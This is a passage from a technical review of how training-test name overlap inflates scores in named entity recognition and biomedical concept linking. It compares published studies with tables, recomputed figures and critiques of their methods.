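| ELMo | 95.9 | 85.8 | 91.8 | 97.1 | 79.9 | 93.4 |
| ELMo without context | 95.8 | 83.5 | 90.7 | 96.9 | 75.5 | 92.4 |
| GloVe | 95.1 | 81.1 | 89.3 | 96.2 | 63.8 | 90.4 |

*F1 scores from the 2020 paper by Taillé and colleagues. "Exact" names are seen with the same capitals and type, and "new" names share no word with a training name of that type. Four of the six representations.*

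On CoNLL-2003, BERT scored 95.7 on names that exactly match a training name, 88.8 on partial matches, and 82.2 on new names. On OntoNotes, all six representations scored within one point of each other on exact matches, but their scores on new names ranged from 63.8 to 81.1. Their overall scores differed by only about three points because only 11% of the mentions are new.

Taillé and colleagues also found that contextual representations raised the best F1 on CoNLL-2003 from 90.7 to 91.8, a gain of 1.1 points, or 1.2% in relative terms. When they trained on CoNLL-2003 and tested on WNUT 2017, where only 7% of the mentions were exact matches, contextual representations raised the best F1 from 37.6 to 42.4, a gain of 4.8 points, or 13% in relative terms.

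The gain is larger on WNUT both because it lacks familiar names and because its tweets and online comments are written very differently from news. Even on exact matches, BERT's F1 fell from 95.7 on CoNLL-2003 to 57.4 on WNUT. A comparison within CoNLL-2003 avoids this difference in style. There, context improved ELMo by 0.1 points on exact matches and 2.3 points on new names. Standard benchmarks therefore understate how much contextual representations help recognize new names, but by less than the contrast between 1.2% and 13% suggests.

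Tu and Lignos report almost the same overall recall on OntoNotes for BERT (89.8%) and Flair (89.4%), but BERT leads by 2.4 points on unseen mentions, while Flair is about half a point better on seen ones. On the Spanish and Dutch test sets, BERT leads both overall and on unseen mentions, so scoring seen and unseen mentions separately does not always change the comparison between the models.

### Why precision is hard to divide

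Tu and Lignos report only recall for seen and unseen mentions. Recall is the share of annotated mentions that a system finds, and each annotated mention is either seen or unseen. Precision is the share of a system's proposed names that are correct, but some proposed names match no annotated mention and so belong to neither group.

Augenstein and colleagues also calculated precision and F1 separately for seen and unseen names, but counted only text that belongs to a real name. This leaves out false alarms on ordinary words, so the scores for both groups are too high. On ACE newswire, for example, Stanford NER has an F1 of 80.8 on seen names and 34.9 on unseen names. The average of these scores, weighted by group size, is about 60, but the system's F1 on the whole test set is 51.5.

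Babl and colleagues consider two ways to calculate precision for unseen names. In their example, a system marks Alice, Bob and Charlie as people in the sentence "Alice and Bob meet at Checkpoint Charlie". Alice occurs in the training set, Bob does not, and marking Charlie as a person is an error.

- Keep the original precision. Two of the three proposed names are correct, so precision is 67%.
- Drop correctly found seen names from the output. Without Alice, one of the two remaining names is correct, so precision is 50%.

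The system found Bob, the only unseen name, so recall on unseen names is 100%. F1 on unseen names is 80% with the original precision, or 67% if Alice is dropped from both the correct answers and the system's output. Removing her only from the correct answers would be a mistake, because the system's correct prediction would then count as an error and lower its precision.

Babl and colleagues kept the original precision. This is easier for other researchers, who only need to recalculate recall, and the original precision still reflects how often the system is right about names in general. They acknowledge that it is normally too high for unseen names, so their inflation figures are lower than if they had dropped seen names.

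### Inflation in five datasets

Babl and colleagues trained three recent systems, DiffusionNER, ASP and ITER, on the full training sets of five datasets. Their result for DiffusionNER on ACE 2005 shows how the calculation works. Its recall is 87.22% on all mentions and 71.00% on unseen ones. Its F1 on the whole test set is 86.73, which implies a precision of about 86.2%. Keeping that precision gives an F1 on unseen mentions of

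2 × 86.2 × 71.0 / (86.2 + 71.0) = 77.9

Babl and colleagues report an F1 score of 77.88, so the inflation is 8.85 points in F1, compared with 16.22 points in recall. The effect on F1 is about half as large because precision stays the same.

Dropping seen names would give a much lower F1. Suppose 82% of the mentions are seen, as in the 2021 paper by Taillé and colleagues. For every 1,000 mentions, DiffusionNER outputs about 1,011 names, of which 139 are wrong. It finds 128 of the 180 unseen mentions. Counting those 128 against all 139 errors gives a precision of 48% and an F1 of about 57. This estimate is rough, because the two groups may have prepared the corpus differently. It is probably also too low, since some of the errors must involve familiar words such as "it". Still, it shows that the inflation in F1 depends heavily on how false alarms are counted.

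| Dataset | Inflation in recall | Inflation in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SciERC (scientific abstracts) | 3.5–3.9 | 1.6–1.9 |
| CoNLL04 (news) | 4.0–6.3 | 2.0–3.2 |
| GENIA (biomedical abstracts) | 6.0–6.9 | 3.2–3.7 |
| ACE 2005 (mixed genres) | 11.9–16.2 | 6.3–8.9 |
| NYT (news) | 14.6–25.8 | 7.7–14.9 |

*Lowest and highest values in points for the three systems, from Babl and colleagues. GENIA has results for only two systems, because ASP did not train successfully on it.*

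In their abstract, Babl and colleagues give a range of 2–10% for the gap in F1. Their detailed results run from 1.62 points, for DiffusionNER on SciERC, to 14.91 points, for ASP on NYT. Five of the 14 results fall outside the abstract's range: all three for SciERC and two of the three for NYT.

Inflation is higher on ACE 2005 than on CoNLL04, although Babl and colleagues found more samples with at least one seen name in CoNLL04. Taillé and colleagues found that 82% of mentions in ACE 2005 and 50% in CoNLL04 were seen, which fits the order in the table better.

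Systems with similar overall scores can differ widely on unseen mentions. On NYT, the three systems have F1 scores between 94.4 and 95.0 on the whole test set, but their scores on unseen mentions range from 79.5 for ASP to 87.4 for DiffusionNER.

### Whether the scores are really inflated

Real text repeats names too, so a score raised by repeated names is not necessarily too high. A system that processes news will encounter "Germany" every day, and it helps if the system has learned that Germany is a place. The score on unseen mentions alone would then underestimate how well the system works in practice. Repetition also does not always come from a careless split. In CoNLL-2003, for example, the test articles are later than the training articles but still repeat names from them.

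Seen mentions are not always a flaw in the test, but the overall score is a fair estimate for practical use only if seen names are as common there as in the test set. Augenstein and colleagues measured what share of the mentions in one corpus use names found in another. Names from OntoNotes newswire cover 57% of the mentions in ACE newswire, but names from the CoNLL-2003 training set cover only 20% of the mentions in OntoNotes newswire. Between collections of tweets, coverage is 3–16%.

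BERT's recall on OntoNotes is 89.8%, with 70% of the mentions seen in training. If its recall on seen and unseen mentions stayed the same, overall recall would fall to 88.1% with 57% of mentions seen and to 81.4% with 10% seen. The actual drop would probably be larger, because even names seen in training are usually harder to recognize in text from a new source, as they were on WNUT.

Benchmark builders can also choose how many test names appear in the training data. In *Padārtha*, Sarkar, Ray and colleagues (2026) chose verses with rare names from the *Mahābhārata*, a Sanskrit epic, as their test set, so 50.5% of its mentions were unseen. The systems they trained, including language models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, had much lower recall on unseen names than on seen ones. The gap therefore extends beyond older taggers and news, but a test set built around rare names doesn't show how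 often new names appear in ordinary text.

All of these studies support the claim that systems do better on seen names than on unseen names. The comparisons by Taillé and colleagues, Tu and Lignos, and Babl and colleagues also support the claim that overall scores can hide differences between systems. There is less evidence that benchmark scores overstate performance in practical use. Augenstein and colleagues show that coverage is often much lower between corpora than within them, but how much this matters depends on the text a system will process.

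Separate scores also cannot show that seeing a name in training makes it easier to recognize, because seen and unseen names differ in other ways. In ReCoNLL, for example, 85% of person mentions but only 18% of location mentions are unseen, so the two groups contain very different types of names. Seen names are also more common in general, so they will often have appeared in a pretrained model's unlabeled text as well. To isolate the effect of the training labels, researchers have to change which names appear in the training or test set while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

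## Scores for seen and unseen names and concepts in biomedical text

Corpora such as NCBI-disease and BC5CDR label mentions with concept identifiers, so researchers can divide unseen mentions into new names for concepts that occur in the training set and names for concepts that do not. This division helps explain why recognition systems miss a name. It matters even more in linking, where the system has to predict the identifier itself.

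### Sorting mentions by name and concept

Some mentions do not fit neatly into Kim and Kang's three groups of known names, new synonyms and new concepts. For example, "MS" might stand for multiple sclerosis in the training set and mitral stenosis in the test set, so the surface form is known but the identifier is new. In a corpus with one entity type, such as NCBI-disease, Kim and Kang count such a mention as a known name. A recognition system there only has to label "MS" as a disease, which it can learn from the training set. In a corpus with many types, such as MedMentions, they count it as a new concept. They give no reason, but a new identifier in such a corpus can also mean a new type, in which case the training label would be wrong for the test mention.

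Other mentions, such as "breast or ovarian cancer", have several identifiers. If the surface form of such a mention is new, it counts as a new synonym when at least one identifier is known and as a new concept when all of them are new. Like the rule for "unknown" identifiers, this rule mostly affects whether a mention counts as a new synonym or a new concept. In corpora with a single entity type, the split between known names and all other mentions depends only on the surface form, so it is more reliable.

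Kim and Kang report only recall for the three groups, because false positives don't belong to any group. They report precision and F1 only for the whole test set.

### Recall on known and new names

Kim and Kang tested four language models with the same architecture but different pretraining text. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and books. BioBERT and BlueBERT started from BERT and were further pretrained on PubMed articles, with clinical notes added for BlueBERT. PubMedBERT was pretrained on PubMed alone. Kim and Kang then trained all four models on the labeled training set, without the development set. The scores are averages over five runs.

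They also tested two dictionaries. One contains only the names labeled in the training set, and the other adds the synonyms that biomedical terminologies list for those names. With both dictionaries, they kept the longer match when two overlapped.

| System | Precision | Recall, all | Known names | New synonyms | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 83.1 | 87.3 | 93.1 | 78.3 | 75.7 |
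| BlueBERT | 82.2 | 86.6 | 93.2 | 76.9 | 72.7 |
| BioBERT | 82.4 | 86.3 | 93.3 | 74.9 | 73.7 |
| BERT | 78.5 | 81.4 | 91.5 | 64.0 | 63.4 |
| Dictionary with synonyms | 75.4 | 67.8 | 96.0 | 32.9 | 0.0 |
| Dictionary of training names | 75.9 | 61.4 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*Results on the diseases in BC5CDR, in percent, from Kim and Kang. The last three columns give recall.*

The dictionary of training names finds more of the known names than any of the language models does. It is wrong more often because it marks every occurrence of a string, but its F1 is still 67.8, compared with 84.3 for BioBERT. Matching memorized strings is therefore enough to reach four fifths of BioBERT's score on this test set. On NCBI-disease, the dictionary's F1 is only 54.0, compared with 88.6 for BioBERT, partly because little more than half of the strings it marks are correct.

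Adding synonyms from a terminology lets the dictionary find only 32.9% of the new synonyms in BC5CDR diseases and 13.8% of those in NCBI-disease, so the terminologies do not list most of these wordings. The added names also cause some errors. The terminology lists "generalized seizures" as a synonym of "seizures", but the BC5CDR annotators marked only "seizures". The dictionary matches the longer name and misses one that it would otherwise have found.

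The recall formula from the previous section also works here. New synonyms make up 20.8% of the BC5CDR disease mentions and new concepts 15.7%, so BioBERT's recall on all unseen mentions is

(0.208 × 74.9 + 0.157 × 73.7) / 0.365 = 74.4%

| Test set | Model | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen | Recall, all | Inflation in points | Recall if 20% were seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | BioBERT | 95.5 | 82.4 | 90.5 | 8.1 | 85.0 |
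| NCBI-disease | BERT | 95.0 | 75.2 | 87.6 | 12.4 | 79.2 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | BioBERT | 93.3 | 74.4 | 86.3 | 11.9 | 78.2 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | BERT | 91.5 | 63.7 | 81.4 | 17.7 | 69.3 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | BioBERT | 97.8 | 85.8 | 93.1 | 7.3 | 88.2 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | BERT | 97.0 | 79.0 | 90.0 | 11.0 | 82.6 |

*Recall on seen mentions and on all mentions is from Kim and Kang. The other figures follow from their results and the corrected shares of each group.*

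BERT's inflation is 11 to 18 points on these three test sets, compared with 4 to 10 points on the news and mixed-genre corpora of Tu and Lignos. The share of seen mentions was often similar in those corpora. The main difference is that BERT's recall drops further on unseen biomedical names. For both models, inflation is smallest on the chemical test set.

The figures in the last column are again calculated with recall held constant within each group, so they are probably too high for text from another source. Some new names are also far harder to find than the average unseen mention. For example, BioBERT trained on BC5CDR diseases found only 3.4% of the mentions of COVID-19.

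Models do not consistently recognize a new name better when it belongs to a known concept. On BC5CDR diseases, all four language models do slightly better on new synonyms of known concepts than on new concepts, by 0.6 to 4.2 points. On chemicals, they all do better on new concepts, by 2.7 to 8.7 points. Kim and Kang's text reverses these two results, so the figures here follow their table. The models are not trained on concept identifiers, and a synonym can look nothing like the name in the training data, so training on "ibuprofen" gives a tagger no obvious help with "Motrin".

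### What pretraining on biomedical text changes

BioBERT and BERT have nearly the same recall on known names, differing by 0.5 points on NCBI-disease, 1.8 on BC5CDR diseases and 0.8 on BC5CDR chemicals. On all unseen mentions together, BioBERT leads by 7.2, 10.6 and 6.8 points. Weighted by group size, unseen mentions account for roughly 77% to 90% of BioBERT's overall advantage, although they make up less than 40% of the mentions. As in news text, overall scores understate how much two models differ on new names.

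Some of BioBERT's apparent generalization could come from exposure to the names during pretraining, so its advantage does not prove that it is better at recognizing entirely new names. A name that is not labeled in the training set may still be common in the unlabeled PubMed text used to pretrain BioBERT. NCBI-disease and BC5CDR consist of PubMed abstracts, so the pretraining text may even include the test abstracts, without their labels.

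In NCBI-disease, abbreviations account for more than half of BioBERT's lead over BERT on new concepts. They make up 32.7% of the new-concept mentions, or about 54. BERT finds 65.2% of these and BioBERT 89.6%, a difference of about 13 mentions, while BioBERT's total lead on new concepts is about 22 mentions. In BC5CDR diseases, only 7.2% of the new-concept mentions are abbreviations. BERT finds 52.8% of them and BioBERT 69.6%, which accounts for about 8 of the 72 additional new-concept mentions that BioBERT finds.

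### How familiar words mislead a model

Kim and Kang also read 100 of BioBERT's errors on new synonyms and new concepts in BC5CDR diseases. They attributed 36 of them to the labels that individual words had in the training set.

In one case, BioBERT marked only "encephalopathy" where the annotators had marked "acute encephalopathy". Every "encephalopathy" in the training set had the tag B, for the first word of a name, so BioBERT started the name there.

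Another sentence gave the abbreviations "ANT-MI" and "INF-MI" in parentheses after the full names "anterior infarction" and "inferior infarction". BioBERT found both full names but neither abbreviation. It splits "ANT-MI" into pieces, and "MI" had appeared only at the beginning of names in the training data.

BioBERT entirely missed the third example, "epithelial defects". In the training set, about 73% of occurrences of "defects" were inside disease names such as "birth defects", but "epithelial" always appeared outside them.

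In all three cases the surface form is new but contains a familiar word, which contributes to the error. Memorization can therefore lower recall on unseen mentions as well as raise it on seen ones. The 36% figure is only a rough estimate of how common the problem is, because it comes from a small sample and depends on Kim and Kang's own judgment of the likely cause.

### Similar sentences and similar names

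A model may also benefit from familiar sentences, even when the names in them are new. Elangovan and colleagues tested this on BC2GM and ChEMU, a corpus of chemical patents with chemical names labeled. They fine-tuned BERT on each corpus and grouped the test items by their single-word similarity to the closest training item.

| Similarity to training text | BC2GM, share of items | Recall | F1 | ChEMU, share of items | Recall | F1 |
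|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 19.8% | 81.1 | 74.5 | 0% | – | – |
| 25 to 50 | 74.1% | 86.9 | 82.4 | 10% | 86.6 | 85.6 |
| 50 to 75 | 5.1% | 90.6 | 87.1 | 60% | 94.0 | 93.7 |
| 75 and above | 0.9% | 77.5 | 78.5 | 30% | 96.7 | 96.7 |

*BERT's scores by similarity of the text, from Elangovan and colleagues.*

On ChEMU, F1 is 11 points higher for the test items most similar to the training data than for the least similar. Patents describe chemical reactions in very repetitive language, and 90% of ChEMU's test items have a similarity of at least 50, compared with only 6% in BC2GM. BERT's overall F1 of 94.1 on ChEMU therefore mostly reflects performance on text that closely resembles its training text.

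On BC2GM, F1 also rises at first but then drops from 87.1 to 78.5 in the most similar group. This group has only 47 of the 5,000 test sentences, and 41 of them have a similarity of 100. Many are fragments that mention no gene, such as copyright notices. Elangovan and colleagues traced the drop in recall to BERT missing names such as "HIV-1 nef" and "capping enzyme" in six sentences whose text also occurs in the training set. They concluded that BERT had not learned these sentences well even though it had trained on them. Alternatively, the annotators may have labeled the two copies differently.

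The drop disappears when the groups are larger. Elangovan and colleagues also divided each test set into four equal parts by similarity. Across these parts, F1 rises steadily with similarity, from 75.4 to 85.9 on BC2GM and from 91.3 to 97.3 on ChEMU.

They then grouped the gene mentions in BC2GM by how similar each name was to the closest training name:

| Similarity to a training name | Share of mentions | Recall |
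|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 16.7% | 84.5 |
| 25 to 50 | 5.6% | 81.8 |
| 50 to 75 | 24.7% | 85.6 |
| 75 and above | 53.0% | 87.8 |

*BERT's recall on gene names, from Elangovan and colleagues.*

Recall is only 3.3 points higher for the most familiar names than for the least familiar. It is 6.9 points higher in the quarter of the test set whose sentences are most similar to the training sentences than in the least similar quarter. Elangovan and colleagues explain that BERT uses the whole sequence around a word to tag it, so familiar surroundings help more than a familiar name. They expect a dictionary to show the opposite pattern.

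The two kinds of similarity are hard to separate, because sentences with similar words often contain the same genes. Even so, the result for gene names is very different from Kim and Kang's finding that BERT's recall on BC5CDR diseases is 28 points higher for seen mentions than for unseen ones.

Some of this difference comes from the grouping. The top group in BC2GM covers 53% of the mentions, but only 36% of the test genes have an exact match in the training set, so the group also includes many unseen names that closely resemble a training name. The lowest group is a better test, and BERT still finds 84.5% of its mentions. Gene names may be easier to recognize by their form, since many are short combinations of capital letters and digits. Overlap in names thus seems to contribute much less to scores on BC2GM than on the disease corpora, a larger contrast than the shares of seen mentions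 alone would suggest.

### Linking with fewer repeated names

Most linking tests give the system the correct span, so accuracy is the share of mentions for which the system chooses the right identifier. If the training set contains the same name with the same identifier, the system can copy the answer.

Tutubalina, Kadurin and Miftahutdinov (2020), in *Fair Evaluation in Concept Normalization*, examined six widely used test sets covering diseases, chemicals, genes and drug side effects. They found that about 80% of the test mentions repeat either another test mention or a name in the training or development set. They removed both kinds of repeats and compared the scores of two linkers before and after.

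One linker is BioSyn, which had the best published results on several of these corpora at the time. It learns from the training mentions to rank synonyms of the correct concept first. The other is a simple baseline that computes a BioBERT vector for the mention and each name in the dictionary, then picks the closest name. The baseline does not learn from labeled examples, but its dictionary includes the names from the training set.

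| Test set | Mentions kept | BioSyn, full | BioSyn, reduced | Baseline, full | Baseline, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | 204 of 960 | 90.7 | 72.5 | 83.9 | 47.5 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 657 of 4,424 | 93.5 | 74.1 | 91.3 | 65.1 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 425 of 5,385 | 96.3 | 83.8 | 94.7 | 79.3 |
| BC2GN (genes) | 985 of 2,987 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| TAC 2017 (side effects in drug labels) | 1,544 of 6,343 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 87.8 | 54.7 |
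| SMM4H 2017 (side effects in tweets) | 831 of 2,500 | 83.8 | 60.5 | 33.9 | 14.3 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Tutubalina and colleagues.*

Without the repeated names in the test sets, BioSyn's average accuracy falls from 91.8% to 76.7%, and the baseline's from 77.7% to 54.9%. The gap between the two linkers also widens in most cases. On NCBI-disease it grows from 6.8 points on the full test set to 25.0 on the reduced one, so the repeated names had hidden most of BioSyn's advantage there.

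The drop of 15 points measures more than train-test overlap, because the reduced sets also leave out repeats within the test set. Frequent test names therefore lose their extra weight, even if they never occur in training. Only 7.9% of the BC5CDR chemical mentions remain, although by Kim and Kang's figures 38.8% have a name that is absent from the training set. Tutubalina and colleagues also removed names that occur in the development set, and they replaced abbreviations with their full forms before comparing names, which makes more names match.

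The reduced sets still share many concepts with the training data. In NCBI-disease, 76 of the 140 remaining concepts (54%) also occur in the training set, compared with 136 of 203 (67%) in the full test set. The 67% is close to the 70% implied by Leaman and colleagues' Jaccard overlap.

BC2GN has the least concept overlap of the six datasets, with only 55 of its 670 test concepts occurring in training, and BioSyn has its smallest drop there, 5.0 points. In the reduced set of tweets, 165 of 201 concepts occur in training, yet BioSyn's accuracy is the lowest of the six, at 60.5%. People on Twitter describe side effects in everyday words that look little like the official medical terms, and having seen a concept in training does not help much if the system can't connect the wording to it.

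Tutubalina and colleagues then trained BioSyn on one corpus and tested it on the reduced test set of another. On BC5CDR diseases, it scored 74.1% after training on diseases, 73.4% after training on chemicals and 73.1% after training on genes. With repeated names removed, disease labels were therefore hardly more useful for linking these diseases than chemical or gene labels. BioSyn seems to learn a general skill of matching different wordings of a term, and disease labels in particular seem to help mostly with names it has already seen. The training data mattered more on NCBI-disease, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 64.7% with chemical labels.

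New wordings make linking harder even when all the concepts are familiar. The training and test sets of Custom CADEC, a dataset of medical forum posts, share no mentions, but every test concept occurs in training. *Deep Neural Models for Medical Concept Normalization in User-Generated Texts* (2019) tests models on three datasets of such text and reports that BERT's accuracy was 7.25% higher with random splits than with custom ones.

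*An analysis of entity normalization evaluation biases in specialized domains* compares NCBI-disease with BB4, a corpus of bacterial habitats. In NCBI-disease, 63.3% of the test examples also occur in the training set, compared with 24.6% in BB4. About a quarter of the test concepts in NCBI-disease are absent from the training set, compared with about half in BB4. BioSyn's accuracy is 30.5 points higher on NCBI-disease, as one would expect from the greater overlap.

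The difference in scores between the two corpora could have other explanations. Almost one in five BB4 mentions is ambiguous (the same words refer to different concepts in different places), compared with fewer than one in twenty in NCBI-disease. BioSyn's text preparation also adds 8.3 points on NCBI-disease but only 2.5 on BB4. C-Norm, a linker its developers had tuned on BB4, scored only 9.0 points higher on NCBI-disease than on BB4. Overlap probably contributes to the difference between the corpora, but the size of that difference depends heavily on the linker.

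The same analysis describes a second way test concepts can leak into an evaluation. Some researchers let the linker choose only among the concepts that occur in the corpus, instead of the whole terminology, although a system in practical use would not have such a list. For NCBI-disease, this reduces the choice from 9,664 concepts to 751. It raised C-Norm's accuracy by 12.5 points but BioSyn's by only 1.2.

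### Linking to concepts that are absent from training

*LongBEL*, a study of linking in three languages, reports separate scores for seen and unseen concepts. Remaki, Tannier and Gérardin (2026) fine-tuned Llama language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to write the name of the correct concept. The program restricts the output to names in the terminology, then looks up the identifier. The systems receive the correct span of each mention and its broad category, such as disorder or chemical. For context, the baseline receives only the sentence that contains the mention.

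| Dataset | Mentions with seen concepts | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Accuracy, all | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMentions (English abstracts) | 79.5% | 82.2 | 47.1 | 75.0 | 27.9 |
| QUAERO-EMEA (French drug documents) | 56.0% | 92.1 | 50.2 | 73.8 | 23.6 |
| DisTEMIST (Spanish, diseases) | 61.7% | 83.8 | 30.0 | 63.2 | 33.2 |
| SympTEMIST (Spanish, symptoms) | 71.2% | 79.1 | 18.6 | 61.7 | 43.1 |
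| MedProcNER (Spanish, procedures) | 73.6% | 86.2 | 18.6 | 68.3 | 49.7 |

*Results for the baseline with 8 billion parameters, from Remaki and colleagues. Inflation is overall accuracy minus accuracy on unseen concepts.*

The most extreme result is for MedProcNER, a dataset of medical procedures mentioned in Spanish clinical reports. The baseline correctly links 86.2% of mentions whose concept occurs in the training data and 18.6% of those whose concept does not, for an overall accuracy of 68.3%.

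The gap is 35 points in English and 42 in French, compared with 54 to 68 in the Spanish datasets. This may be partly because the Spanish terminology has fewer names per concept, which gives a linker fewer known wordings to match with the text. It averages 1.5, compared with 2.1 for MedMentions and 2.4 for the French dataset. On MedProcNER, the baseline links 97.0% of mentions correctly when they are identical to a listed name of their concept, and 61.9% when they are not. MedMentions also has about 17 times as many mentions as the largest of the Spanish datasets, so a model has more examples from which to learn to connect different wordings.

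These gaps combine the effect of having seen a concept in training with the effect of having seen its exact name, because many mentions of seen concepts use a name that also occurs in training. Remaki and colleagues do not separate known names from new synonyms, so their results do not show how much accuracy comes from each effect.

More context helps in some datasets. Remaki and colleagues' own system, LongBEL, takes as input the whole document and a list of the concepts it has already chosen for earlier mentions. It raises accuracy on unseen concepts in MedMentions from 47.1% to 59.1%, but on seen concepts only from 82.2% to 84.6%. Almost all of the overall gain comes from concepts that occur repeatedly in one document. For example, the sentence-level baseline linked "ND" to nicotine dependence where the text had earlier defined it as neurological deterioration. In the Spanish clinical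 reports, concepts seldom recur, and accuracy on unseen procedures rises only from 18.6% to 20.6%.

### Why new concepts are harder to link than to recognize

Kim and Kang's recognition results can be grouped like Remaki and colleagues' linking results by combining known names and new synonyms as mentions of seen concepts. BioBERT's recall is then 91.9% on seen concepts and 84.1% on new ones for NCBI-disease, 88.7% and 73.7% for BC5CDR diseases, and 95.7% and 87.0% for BC5CDR chemicals. The gap is 8 to 15 points in recognition, compared with 35 to 68 points in linking. The datasets and models differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

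A recognition system only has to decide which words form a name and which of a few types it has. The form of the name and the sentence around it are often enough. For example, in "patients with X syndrome", X is part of a disease name whatever it refers to. A linker has to pick one concept out of 276,670 in the Spanish terminology or about 2.4 million in the one for MedMentions. Knowing the broad category narrows the choice, but the sentence may show that a mention is a procedure without showing which one.

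Training a model to give identifiers for some concepts can do little to help it with new ones. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) tested this directly in *From Memorization to Generalization*. They fine-tuned a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each of three terminologies to give the identifier for a term presented without surrounding text. Each model trained on 200 pairs of terms and identifiers, with each pair phrased as five different prompts. They then tested the models on the training pairs and on pairs left out of training.

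For the Gene Ontology, which gives codes such as GO:0005634 to parts of a cell, the model learned 77.0% of the training pairs that it had previously got wrong. On the other terms, it gained 0.7% and lost 1.8% that it had previously got right, so it became slightly worse. The codes are arbitrary, so learning that GO:0005634 means "nucleus" doesn't help the model with the code for any other part of the cell. For the Human Phenotype Ontology, a list of signs and symptoms, the model learned only 2.5% of the training pairs and 0.3% of the others. Its codes are also arbitrary but much rarer in published articles, so the model had probably seen few of them before.

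Results differed for gene symbols, since a symbol such as TP53 resembles the name "tumor protein p53". After the model was trained to give the protein name for a gene symbol, its answers changed from wrong to right on 13.9% of the unseen pairs. Pericharla and colleagues present this as generalization, but answers also changed from right to wrong on 6.0% of the unseen pairs, so the net gain was 7.9 points. In the opposite direction, from protein to gene, 7.0% changed from wrong to right and 4.6% from right to wrong.

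This test is harder than ordinary linking, in which a system can search the terminology. BioSyn and LongBEL match a mention with concept names and then look up the code, so they can link to a concept that has no training example. Their accuracy on new concepts depends on whether one of the listed names is close enough to the wording in the text.

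## Experiments that replace names or vary the overlap

The performance gap between seen and unseen names could come from memorization, or seen names could be inherently easier to recognize. To distinguish these explanations, several groups have changed the names or the amount of overlap while keeping the rest of the data as similar as possible.

### Why seen names may be easier

Names seen in training are more common in general than unseen names and differ from them in type. They also tend to be short, which gives fewer opportunities for boundary errors, and many follow familiar patterns.

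How often a seen name occurs in the training set also matters. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pretrained models learn mainly from frequent patterns and largely fail to recognize rare entities. A model may have learned much less about a name that occurs once in the training set than about one that occurs 500 times, even though both count as seen.

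An ideal experiment would train two copies of a system, one with a particular name among its training labels and one without, and test both on the same sentence containing that name. Published experiments approximate this in different ways.

### Replacing names with random strings

Lin and colleagues replaced the names in ACE 2005 with random strings of words. They chose this corpus because its annotators marked descriptions and pronouns as well as names. In a corpus that labels only names, a model would have to label a random string that replaced "Putin" but ignore "he" in a very similar sentence.

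They trained and tested a BERT tagger on the original corpus and on two altered versions, with the replacements in both the training and test sets:

- Consistent strings: every occurrence of a name becomes the same random string. This removes name regularity, because the strings do not look like names, but a name that was in both sets still is.
- One-off strings: every occurrence gets its own random string. This removes name regularity and almost all overlap, so the model has only the context to go on.

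| Version | A training sentence | A test sentence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | Putin concluded his two days of talks. | Putin will face re-election in March 2004. | 81.76 |
| Consistent strings | the united concluded his two days of talks. | the united will face re-election in March 2004. | 62.28 |
| One-off strings | the united concluded his two days of talks. | which girl will face re-election in March 2004. | 51.58 |

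*Examples and overall F1 from Lin and colleagues, who call the two altered versions name permutation and mention permutation.*

Removing the regularity of names lowers F1 by 19.5 points, and also removing the train-test overlap lowers it by another 10.7. The second drop measures how much overlap helps when names have no other recognizable features. Removing the overlap between real names would probably lower F1 by less, because a model can recognize many new names by their form.

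The losses vary widely by entity type. F1 for people falls from 86.3 to 73.4 with consistent strings and to 61.8 with one-off strings. For weapons, it falls from 74.7 to 33.3 and 9.4, respectively. F1 may fall less for people partly because that type includes pronouns. If every "he" becomes the same string, the model gets many training examples of that string.

Lin and colleagues also scored seen and unseen mentions separately:

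| Version | Precision, seen | Precision, unseen | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 83.37 | 72.97 | 89.08 | 79.11 |
| Consistent strings | 82.47 | 38.29 | 76.31 | 46.72 |
| One-off strings | – | 49.40 | – | 54.01 |

*Results in percent, from Lin and colleagues. With one-off strings, almost every mention is unseen.*

With consistent strings, recall is 30 points higher on seen mentions than on unseen ones, compared with a 10-point gap for the original names. The strings are random in both groups, so the seen ones can't be easier because of how they look. This is good evidence that the model can memorize arbitrary strings, but not quite conclusive, because the sentences around seen and unseen mentions may still differ.

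The drop in recall on unseen mentions, from 79% to 47%, shows how much a model normally relies on the form of a new name. Lin and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in Wikipedia sentences that mention films, television series, songs and books, whose titles can be almost any phrase. The training set contained 27% of the test mentions, and recall was 86.3% on seen titles and 71.1% on unseen ones. Titles still have some regular features, such as capital letters, and Wikipedia often introduces them with phrases like "in the film".

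### Whether overlap discourages learning from context

Surprisingly, the model does better on unseen mentions with one-off strings than with consistent ones. Precision is 49.40% against 38.29%, and recall is 54.01% against 46.72%. The same is true for each of the four entity types with enough examples to compare, which are people, organizations, facilities and geopolitical entities such as countries.

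Lin and colleagues infer that high mention coverage makes models worse at recognizing new names. A model that can label most mentions by remembering their strings can do so without learning much from the sentences around them. When each string appears only once, memorizing does not help, so the model has to use the context.

This is plausible, but the two sets of scores cover different mentions. With consistent strings, the unseen group is the roughly 42% of mentions (about 960) whose original names are absent from the training set. With one-off strings, it is nearly the whole test set of 2,314 mentions, and its precision and recall give an F1 of 51.6, the same as the overall score.

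The larger group includes the pronouns and frequent names that used to be seen, and their sentences may be easier. If recall on the original 42% was 46.72% in both versions, recall on the other 58% would only have to be 59.2% to produce the 54.01% overall. A difference of 12 or 13 points between the two groups would therefore explain the whole improvement in recall, without any change in how well the model learned from context.

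The precision figures are even harder to compare. When the model wrongly marks an ordinary phrase as a name, the error usually counts as unseen because the phrase is not a name in the training data. With consistent strings, such errors from the whole test set count against a group of only 960 mentions, which lowers its precision, while with one-off strings they count against all 2,314. Scoring both versions on the same 960 mentions would remove the problem for recall, but Lin and colleagues do not report those scores.

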